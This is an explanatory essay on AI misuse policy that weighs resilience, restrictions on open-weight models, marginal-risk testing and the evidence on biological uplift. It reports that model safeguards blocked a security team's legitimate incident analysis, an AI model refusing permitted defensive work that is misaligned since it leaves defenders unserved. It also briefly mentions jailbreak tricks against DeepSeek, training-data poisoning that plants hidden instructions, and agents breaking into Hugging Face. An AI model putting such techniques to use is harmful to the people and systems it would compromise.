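| Initial harm | Defence | Use AI to find and repair flaws; share warnings between operators |
| Wider damage | Remedy | Give hospitals backup power; rehearse restarting the grid |

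The first two types change the capability or its spread. The last three are *adaptation*, which Bernardi and colleagues define as reducing the expected damage from a given capability at a given level of spread. They draw a comparison with climate policy, where countries both cut emissions and build flood defences. They want both kinds of measure for AI, but think people worried about the most advanced systems have focused too much on the first kind.

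Partial measures can combine to give strong protection. Suppose avoidance prevents half of all attacks, defence defeats four fifths of the rest, and remedies cut the damage from those that succeed by three fifths. The expected damage is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4 per cent of what it would be without these measures. A restriction on access that kept out 96 per cent of attackers would reduce it by the same amount. But if the restriction failed completely, the damage would return to 100 per cent, whereas if defence failed completely and the other two measures still worked, it would rise only to 20 per cent.

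These numbers are invented, and real measures may fail together, since a government that neglects one may neglect all three. How much to rely on each measure also depends on the threat. Engineers can restart a power grid, but deaths from a pandemic are permanent, so defences against biological threats have to work earlier in the sequence.

AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives road safety as a precedent. Deaths rose with the number of cars for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970, even though there were more and more cars and they were no slower. Seat belts, airbags, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. This suggests that adaptation can eventually work, but slowly. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments also took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

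### Matches and buildings

Fire is an older example. Anyone can buy matches, and a single match can burn down a building full of people. Nielsen observes that society handles this by protecting buildings and the people in them, with better materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by putting guardrails on matches. Safety matches are harder to light by accident, but they still work for arson. In the United States, fire protection cost more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, nearly 2 per cent of economic output.

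Nielsen compares making one AI system refuse dangerous requests to making one brand of match safe. He would put much more effort into making the world hard to harm. In an example he calls slightly tongue-in-cheek, he says laboratory space built to contain dangerous germs costs only a few times as much as San Francisco property, so people might be able to afford to protect most of the buildings they use if biological disasters became frequent or severe enough.

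Nielsen expects the market to undersupply safety that mainly protects people who aren't customers, as it has with pollution and fire, so governments would have to require it or pay for it. Airlines pay for safety because passengers stop flying with companies whose planes crash. But most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have used the AI that helped make it, so its developer would lose few customers by ignoring them.

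Protecting society in this way can be intrusive too. Fire safety and disease control depend on surveillance, which gives the people who conduct it power over everyone else. Nielsen hopes for systems designed to limit this power, such as encryption that lets a DNA company check an order for dangerous sequences without reading the rest. He concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this in general.

Most countries let anyone buy matches but require a licence for explosives. The fire comparison therefore supports wide access to an AI capability only if its worst misuse resembles a house fire, which firefighters can contain. It doesn't support wide access to a capability that provides what Nielsen calls a dominant recipe for ruin, because no safety measure comparable to a building code would help against one.

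Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2023 for *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, rather than slow all technology down, and he prefers defences that don't put a central authority in charge of everybody. Bernardi and colleagues cite him when they recommend that governments encourage AI companies to build defensive systems and make them available. If the best private models stay ahead of the ones attackers can get, defenders could use each generation of models against threats from the one before. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, but many of the defences she has in mind, such as masks, don't involve AI.

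### Is AI a normal technology?

The argument so far assumes that society can adapt to AI roughly as it adapted to cars and fire. Kapoor and Narayanan defended a version of this assumption in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which compared AI to electricity and the internet. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson called their essay one of the best and wisest things he had read about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong.

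Thompson accepts that new technologies are normally dangerous until regulation catches up, and that attack and defence normally reach a new balance without destroying the world. He also finds that the economic evidence mostly fits the "normal" view. But he worries that AI, unlike cars, may learn to improve itself and quickly acquire frightening abilities.

He worries about misuse because a model can develop new abilities that its developer didn't plan or predict. He thinks this makes AI abnormal and justifies "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. A supporter could add that nobody can prepare a defence against an ability nobody expects, but a government can at least hold back a model until someone finds out what it can do.

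Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Since Thompson had left the word "extraordinary" vague, they proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, especially when less restrictive remedies exist.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse.
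- It bypasses the normal democratic process, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of the three marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary pre-release testing low on this scale and consider export controls on chips a modest measure. An emergency order banning open-weight models before anyone had misused one would have all three.

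Some of their own remedies are slightly extraordinary by the second criterion. For example, they want better screening of synthetic biology orders, and almost all the customers this would inconvenience are honest. Screening differs in degree from controlling who may use a general-purpose model, as they would probably agree, because checking a few purchases interferes with far fewer people.

#### How restrictions grow

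Kapoor and Narayanan fear that modest restrictions will expand. A government that wants to keep a capability from spreading has to control open-weight models, then paid access to private ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask anyone who wants extraordinary measures to specify in advance where those measures would stop.

Proponents give two examples of US officials first seeking restrictions that were too broad. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime. During the dispute over encryption, the US government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, and protesters printed encryption code on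 T-shirts. The government later gave up most of its restrictions on encryption, which now protects online banking and shopping.

These cases show that governments can overreach, but they are weak evidence about biological weapons. Neither bomb recipes nor encryption gave one person the means to kill millions, so being too permissive about them risked less harm than it might with AI.

#### One barrier or many

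Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nonproliferation is fragile because it depends on a single chokepoint. One technical breakthrough that made powerful models cheap to train could suddenly make it ineffective, and the damage would be worse if the government had neglected other defences. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) agrees that developers lose control of published weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

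Supporters' best example of resilience is computer security. When worms and viruses first spread across the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and delivering fixes faster. Nobody restricted computers. Automated tools that find flaws better than unaided humans have been freely available for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

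Those tools only find flaws, but AI agents can now also do much of the work of planning and carrying out an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026) that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now think it plausible that AI will shift the advantage to attackers, although they still see resilience as the answer to malicious users. Their admission supports Thompson's claim that abilities can arrive faster than experts expect, but not his remedy.

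They had already conceded in their reply to Thompson that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are at real risk, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They therefore disagree with the moderate supporters of restriction mostly about how to use the time gained.

#### Why governments neglect resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments haven't invested more in resilience because the work is divided among so many institutions. A restriction needs one decision by the president and compliance from a handful of companies, while resilience needs legislation, money, cooperation between agencies, and changes in how thousands of hospitals and utilities work. They think the US government has become bad at this kind of task because too many people can block or delay it. Restricting AI companies is also more satisfying, since the burden falls on those who created the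 risk.

This explanation is persuasive, but it creates a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's position. A government that can't fund and coordinate resilience in ordinary times may not manage it in the next two years, and a restriction that it can carry out may be more useful than a better plan that it can't. They reply that learning to make policy properly would help with every future technology, which is probably true but doesn't make the learning faster.

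### When adaptation is too slow

The main weakness of strengthening society is that it is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Nielsen has the same worry.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. They admit that AI may produce problems faster than institutions can complete the cycle. Road safety could improve through trial and error because each crash killed few people and there were many to learn from, but a society may not get a second attempt after an engineered pandemic.

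Several threats may also appear at once. Suppose the buffer is twelve months and the same officials need eight months to prepare for each threat. If one threat appears, they finish with four months to spare. If three appear at once and the officials deal with them in turn, they finish after eight, sixteen and twenty-four months, so society is unprepared for two of them when the buffer ends. Hiring more people would help, but experts in infrastructure or vaccines are scarce, and they would be needed for all three threats at the same time.

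Toner concedes that she wouldn't "particularly like our chances" if several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption, international turmoil and AI systems that people couldn't control. Even a single threat could come too soon. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly made models already in public hands much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer in which to adapt. The breakthrough that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to defeat nonproliferation would therefore defeat last-minute adaptation too, and only defences that society had already built would still help.

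Toner nevertheless thinks using the buffer is a better plan than restricting access, partly because many more people can contribute. A state government or a hospital can improve its own defences without waiting for an international agreement.

### Slowing the frontier to gain time

If society needs more time, another option is to slow AI development itself. Amodei (2026) proposed this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, after years of thinking a slowdown made little sense. He lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers, but his main reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done far more damage if they had been more capable.

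He doesn't want to halt training. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it permanently, with access like an employee's, to check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Governments would have to help, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult.
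3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify it.

According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time. He also wants stronger controls on chips and better protection against theft, so that China doesn't overtake the United States during the slowdown.

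Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make their systems more reliable. Society could also use that time to work on vaccines and more secure power grids, but his plan includes no way to make that happen.

In Toner's terms, this is a frontier target. It is easier to enforce than a ban on a fixed level of ability because few companies are involved and their data centres are hard to hide. But slowing the frontier lengthens the adaptation buffer only under certain conditions.

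Suppose the leading company would develop a dangerous ability in January, and open-weight models would match it in September. Now suppose the leader slows down and develops the ability in May instead. If open-weight developers keep their old pace, the ability still becomes widely available in September. Defenders then have four months with the leader's model instead of eight, so the slowdown has made them worse off. If open-weight developers depend on copying the leader, or slow down too, they match it the following January. Defenders still have eight months with the leader's model, and society has four more months beforehand to prepare. Amodei's second and third steps therefore matter more than his first for preventing misuse.

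They are also the steps that need governments. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, while President Trump rejected it and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may improve itself, and pace frontier development as a whole. Such a law in the United States would slow American companies but leave foreign developers of open-weight models free to catch up, and the adaptation buffer would shrink as they did.

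## The case for broad access

Foreign developers who publish their models could defeat an American slowdown, and by the summer of 2026 some of their models were very good. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier and much cheaper to use. US officials discussed sanctions against Chinese developers and a ban on American companies using their models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations responded with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government not to restrict open weights.

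Anthropic was the best-known company that didn't sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But Amodei wrote in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". The dispute is therefore about the few most capable models. Supporters of broad access make four arguments for publishing them: defenders and scientists outside favoured institutions need them, wide distribution checks abuses of power, outsiders can examine a published model, and restrictions at home let foreign developers take the market.

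### People whom the gatekeepers leave out

Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier models to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards, which were meant to stop attackers, blocked the requests. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

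As with the CDC, somebody could have arranged access beforehand, but with open weights nobody has to predict who will need help. Still, the case doesn't show that defenders need published weights at the frontier. One of the best open Chinese models was good enough here, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that those models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

Scientists and other users have further reasons to want the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to an outside company. Researchers who simulate human behaviour, including abusive speech, need a model that doesn't filter out such speech. Mozilla's *The State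 of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on phones without a signal.

None of these uses requires help with pathogens or cyberattacks, so a restriction limited to dangerous capabilities would still allow them. Computer security is a harder case because defenders need some of the same abilities as attackers. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that protection will depend on defensive AI spreading to individual firms and people, and that assigning oversight to a few licensed bodies would slow that spread.

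### Howard's argument from power

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes the best-known argument that restrictions concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote it in response to a proposal to license frontier models. He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made impossible to misuse. In his view, developers can prevent misuse only by keeping the model itself from the public and offering a narrow service, such as ChatGPT. But the developers' own staff would still have the full model, which they could retrain, study and use without limits.

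Howard argues that restricting access to a very powerful AI would give the people who kept the full model an enormous advantage over everyone else. Others who wanted power would try to get the full model too. They could steal it, find a job that came with access, or train their own, which Howard said in 2023 would cost about $100 million. He concludes that a restriction would leave the technology with the rich and the unscrupulous, and that ordinary people would be unable to defend themselves.

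He also argues that ordinary liability for harm is enough if AI turns out to be only moderately important, and that licensing would put AI in very few hands if it turns out to be the most powerful technology in history. He would rather regulate how people use AI and secure the things an attacker needs. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, for example, securing all the printers would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than policing the world's computers.

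Howard's own proposal also faces the second half of the dilemma, because an AI that could let a company dominate society might also let a few individuals kill millions of people. Publishing it would reduce the first danger but increase the second. Howard replies that most people would use it to create and protect. That is surely true, but if a million people have the means of mass murder, a very small fraction of them could still carry it out. His remedy of securing laboratories and printers may be right for biology, but someone would have to finish that work before the weights are released.

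Publishing weights also equalises power less than Howard suggests. A company with a thousand times as many chips as its critics can run roughly a thousand times as many copies of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open models are unlikely to make the market for chips and computing less concentrated. They make the more modest claim that open weights stop a handful of companies from deciding for everyone what an AI may say. Howard's essay is more persuasive against a single controller, who might use a monopoly on AI to seize power, than against an arrangement in which several companies keep their newest models private and publish older ones.

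### Scrutiny by outsiders

Anyone with the weights can test a model without its developer's permission. American researchers have found weaknesses in Chinese models this way. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get past its safeguards, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet.

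This kind of checking could also help rival governments reach agreements. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that open-weight models are unusually well suited to joint rules because researchers in either country can check whether a model complies without trusting the other side.

But weights reveal only part of how a model works. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the full account of training data that a strict definition of open source requires. Someone can plant a hidden instruction in a model by adding as few as 250 doctored documents to its training data, and outsiders may be unable to find it in the finished model.

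The comparison with open-source software also has a weakness. When an outsider finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers repair it, and nearly all users want the new version. But people who want a published model's help making a weapon will keep the old version after an outsider discovers the danger. Scrutiny is therefore most useful before publication, and a developer could allow it by giving outside researchers access to the weights without releasing them to everybody. Supporters of openness have some reason to doubt that companies would voluntarily give critics this access.

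### Restrictions at home and models from abroad

When the US government made Anthropic switch off its Fable 5 model in June 2026, developers who lost access turned to GLM-5.2, which cost a sixth as much. According to the Hindustan Times' *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, GLM-5.2 overtook Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different AI models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional study which found that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60 per cent of American usage on OpenRouter that August. The American models could cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its own model on top of one from Moonshot.

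Supporters of openness conclude that restricting American models mainly changes which models people use. If the replacements have weaker safeguards, the restriction could increase misuse. Amodei accepts part of this argument. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes him saying that a ban on Chinese models in the United States would achieve little, because bad actors are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

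His remark also exposes a gap in the argument, because a business that switches from Claude to GLM-5.2 to save money is a commercial loss for Anthropic but doesn't make a pandemic more likely. Withholding an American model prevents very little misuse if foreign developers have already published a model with the same dangerous ability, but if they are four months behind, it delays access to that ability by four months. Chinese weights may also not remain available abroad, since China's Commerce Ministry has reportedly considered limiting foreign downloads.

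Companies on both sides of the debate have a commercial interest in the outcome. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun, a competition specialist, who thinks many of the closed companies' fears are sincere but notes that cheap open models threaten their business. Nvidia is open to the same suspicion because it sells the chips that open models run on.

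#### A trade with the American companies

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposed a compromise in October 2026. American AI companies want Congress to exempt them from parts of competition law so they can work together against security threats, including theft and *distillation* (training a model on the answers of a better one). The proposal, which the institute's *New Policy Memo* credits to Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, would grant the exemption but require any company that used it to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

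The schedule matters because American companies now publish weights only when they choose to, so a business can't plan around the next release. Chinese models are cheap partly because many hosting companies can offer the same one and compete on price, and regular releases would lower the price of American models in the same way. The evaluation is supposed to detect dangerous abilities while the developer can still keep the model private.

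Gupta, Fuller and Speer admit that few models would qualify for such a release. A model has to compete with Chinese ones and be safe to publish, without giving away the company's secrets. The number that qualify could fall to zero. If the best Chinese open model could help somebody make a biological weapon, an American model good enough to beat it might fail the evaluation. The evaluators would then have to block the release and leave the market to China, or approve it because the harm was already available elsewhere. Approving it would in effect let the least careful foreign developer set the American standard.

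### Counting only the added harm

The argument that dangerous help is "already available elsewhere" should be judged by a model's *marginal risk*, which is the harm it adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models, after accounting for society's defences. Kapoor and colleagues set out a six-step test for this. An assessor identifies the threat, describes the risk before the model, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

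Email fraud is a convenient example. A criminal pretends to be a supplier and asks office workers to pay a false invoice. Criminals did this long before AI, and email filters already block most of their messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Emails sent | Share that gets past filters | Recipients who pay | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
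| Closed models only | 1,250,000 | 1% | 2 in 1,000 | 25 |
| An open model as well | 1,500,000 | 1% | 2 in 1,000 | 30 |
| Open model, improved filters | 1,500,000 | 0.5% | 2 in 1,000 | 15 |
| Open model whose emails fool the filters | 1,500,000 | 3% | 2 in 1,000 | 90 |

In the test, the open model adds 20 victims compared with a world without AI, but only five compared with a world that already has closed models. An alarming study might instead report that the model can write 1.5 million convincing emails, which doesn't measure the added harm. Better filters would remove most of that harm. These results assume that filters work as well on AI-written emails as on others. If they don't, as in the last row, the open model adds 65 victims to the 25 that closed models already cause.

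When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of its steps. In their own analysis, they judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but found that open image models had made it much easier to produce fake sexual pictures of real people. This was already causing serious harm and was hard to defend against. In biology, they cited two studies in which access to a language model was not significantly more helpful than access to the internet.

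These results are a poor guide to the models of 2026. The paper's examples of open models include Llama 2, which would have cost about $6 million to train at the prices of the time. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists more than a dozen important releases since then, ending with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to such tools than attackers, and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan have since conceded that AI may shift that balance towards attackers. The method is still sound, but somebody has to repeat the assessment for each new generation of models.

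Repeating the test is a problem because every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10 per cent, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. An assessor should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed starting point. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test also doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness and can't measure dangers that nobody has thought of.

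### The encryption precedent

Supporters of openness often say that the US government tried this kind of restriction on encryption and regretted it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. The version they could easily sell abroad was weak, with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France found one in eight days by trying them on his laboratory's computers.

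The government investigated Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. In 1993 the Clinton administration had proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while the government held copies of the keys, but hardly anybody wanted to buy it. Courts later began to treat encryption code as protected speech, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the export limits. The restrictions were still causing trouble in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could force many websites to fall back on the weak export-grade encryption that their software still supported.

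The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* concludes that officials who notice a misuse tend to treat the technology itself as the threat and try to ban it too soon. It recommends that regulators punish harmful conduct instead of restricting code.

The encryption precedent is good evidence that trying to recall software is futile once people have copied it, but much weaker evidence that copying makes people safer. Encryption mainly protects its users, because each extra bit in a key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key and adds almost no work for the user. Criminals can use it to hide, but it doesn't carry out their crimes for them. An AI that helps design pathogens gives defenders no such advantage, since people who have a copy still don't have a vaccine. An AI that finds software flaws is somewhere in between, because it helps both attackers and the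 people who fix the flaws.

The legal precedent may not carry over either. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the US First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still class limits on open release as a form of "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before publication, which American courts are usually reluctant to allow.

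### Releases that nobody can recall

The main reply to all four arguments is that a developer can't take back published weights. Nvidia and the other signatories concede this, but answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models aren't safe either, because thieves can steal them and they can fail in ways outsiders don't see. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits a hosted service better than published weights, which nobody can withdraw after the harm has been demonstrated.

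Howard's better answer is that restrictions can be irreversible too. A licensing board and a few dominant companies would gain power and profits and fight to keep them, and undoing a bad rule can take decades. This is a good reason to be wary of permanent licensing, but a weaker argument against a short delay that ends automatically.

Thinking Machines, a developer that supports open weights, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that release is irreversible. It proposes thorough safety testing, research into whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, staged release, and help for defenders. Tech Policy Press likewise opposes a ban on open models but sees no reason to exempt a model from testing just because its developer plans to publish it.

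The value of a delay depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Suppose that publishing the weights now instead of in six months is worth $1 billion to users, who can use the model as a hosted service in the meantime. Suppose also that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having an undiscovered ability that would cause $10 trillion of damage, and that six months of monitored use would reveal half of all such abilities in time. Waiting then avoids $5 billion of expected harm, well above its $1 billion cost. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, waiting avoids only $50 million, far less than it costs. Waiting also achieves little if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

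## How far AI has lowered the barrier to mass harm

Delaying a model is worthwhile only if the model would help someone who wanted to kill large numbers of people. AI might help in three ways, and people on both sides of the debate tend to cite evidence about one as if it settled the others.

- It might help novices do known things. Somebody with no training might make a pathogen that specialists already know how to make, or break into a network with methods that professional hackers use every day. This raises the number of capable people.
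- It might help experts do more. A trained virologist or hacker might finish sooner, or manage alone what used to take a team. The number of capable people hardly changes, but each of them can do more damage.
- It might discover new dangers, such as a weapon or a weakness that nobody knew about. Anyone who learned of the discovery could then use it, perhaps without an AI.

A model could be an excellent assistant to a virology professor but almost useless to someone with no laboratory experience. Even a model that helped both might never discover anything.

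### Money and intent were not enough

In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines during the morning rush hour. They killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Aum's biological programme was much less successful than its chemical one. The cult tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died, partly because the strain was a harmless one used in animal vaccines. The cult had money and trained scientists, but it seems to have lacked people with enough practical experience to notice what was going wrong.

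An AI might give that kind of help, which is why several people who work on biological risk mentioned Aum to The Irish Times' reporters. But Aum may also have failed because it was secretive and its leaders were erratic, and an AI would not have fixed either problem. Its sarin worked and its anthrax did not, so the barrier was higher for some weapons than for others. We can't know what Aum would have managed with a good AI model, but an experiment can at least measure whether such models help beginners in a laboratory.

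### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment so far, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so the trial tested their capabilities rather than the help available from their public versions.

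The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three form the core of *reverse genetics*, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which ones came from participants with access to AI.

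| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row is the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, and it shows no benefit from AI. But the numbers are so small that one more success in the AI group would have made the two groups practically equal, and a few more would have made AI look very helpful.

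The results of the cell-growing task weakly suggest that AI helped. The difference between the full groups narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but that was one of many comparisons, some of which will appear significant by chance. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true effect lies in that range, which runs from cutting a novice's chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86 per cent.

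The model's estimate for completing the whole core sequence was a 1.32-fold advantage, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. That is lower than the 2.7-fold advantage that would come from multiplying 1.4 across three tasks in a row.

#### What the trial rules out

The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't turn ordinary students into competent virologists in eight weeks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, against 12 per cent of the others. Far fewer in both groups did, and the expected large gap between the groups didn't appear.

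The trial is poor evidence that AI gives no help. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Anthropic claimed in the same period that its models might double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas. The trial's results are compatible with a doubling. A tripling on a typical task lies outside the interval, though Anthropic may have been measuring something different.

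Suppose AI multiplied the number of people able to make a dangerous virus by such a ratio. If the number of attackers needed for devastation is uncertain over four orders of magnitude, as in Bostrom's calculation, a 1.4-fold increase would add about 4 percentage points to the risk, a 2.62-fold increase about 10, and a tenfold increase 25. Success at a laboratory exercise is only a rough stand-in for the number of capable people, but these figures suggest that effects too small for the trial to detect could still be worth worrying about.

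A real attacker would have a harder time than the participants in some ways. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, whereas an attacker would have to set up a laboratory and obtain the materials, possibly from companies that screen DNA orders. The researchers also simplified some tasks, and nobody had to combine the steps into a complete project. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a novice could carry out the whole project alone.

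In other ways an attacker would have it easier. The participants had eight weeks and one four-hour lesson in using AI, and they were not allowed to study at home. An attacker could spend years, practise asking better questions and get help from friends. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

#### Why AI helped so little

Both groups of participants named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. People who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. By the end, the AI group had become less confident that AI was helping, while the group without it had become more confident that it would have helped.

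The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. But when participants had to assemble DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and a beginner couldn't tell they were wrong.

Some of these obstacles may last longer than others. Newer models should make fewer errors about DNA, and Hong and colleagues mention that more specialised systems had already reduced them. Poor manual technique and an untrained eye are harder to fix with a better chatbot. But people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, even where they didn't finish more often. A longer trial might have shown a larger benefit if they were merely slow, but more time with the same models would have helped less if the last steps depended on skills that AI couldn't teach.

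The trial was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, which have an interest in reassuring results. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The trial also left little room for bias because its main outcome was registered beforehand and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in. The more serious problem is that participants did most of their work with models older than GPT-5, which they got only in the sixth week. No one has published a comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026.

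### Why experts may gain more

The models that helped novices so little had done well in written tests. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), the research behind TIME's headline about AI outsmarting virus experts, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, some with photographs. The questions were chosen to have answers that are hard to find online. Virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialisms. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the virologists.

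In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who could use o3, a model that outscored most virologists on a written test, completed the core tasks no more often than people without it.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to who asks the questions. Specialists wrote the test, so each question already contained the right details in the right vocabulary. Unlike a virologist, a novice whose cell cultures are dying may not know which details matter and can't recognise a bad answer from the model. High scores on the test are therefore better evidence that AI helps experts than that it helps beginners.

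The scores don't measure practical ability directly either. The virologists who averaged 22 per cent are presumably good at virology, so the test must leave out much of their skill.

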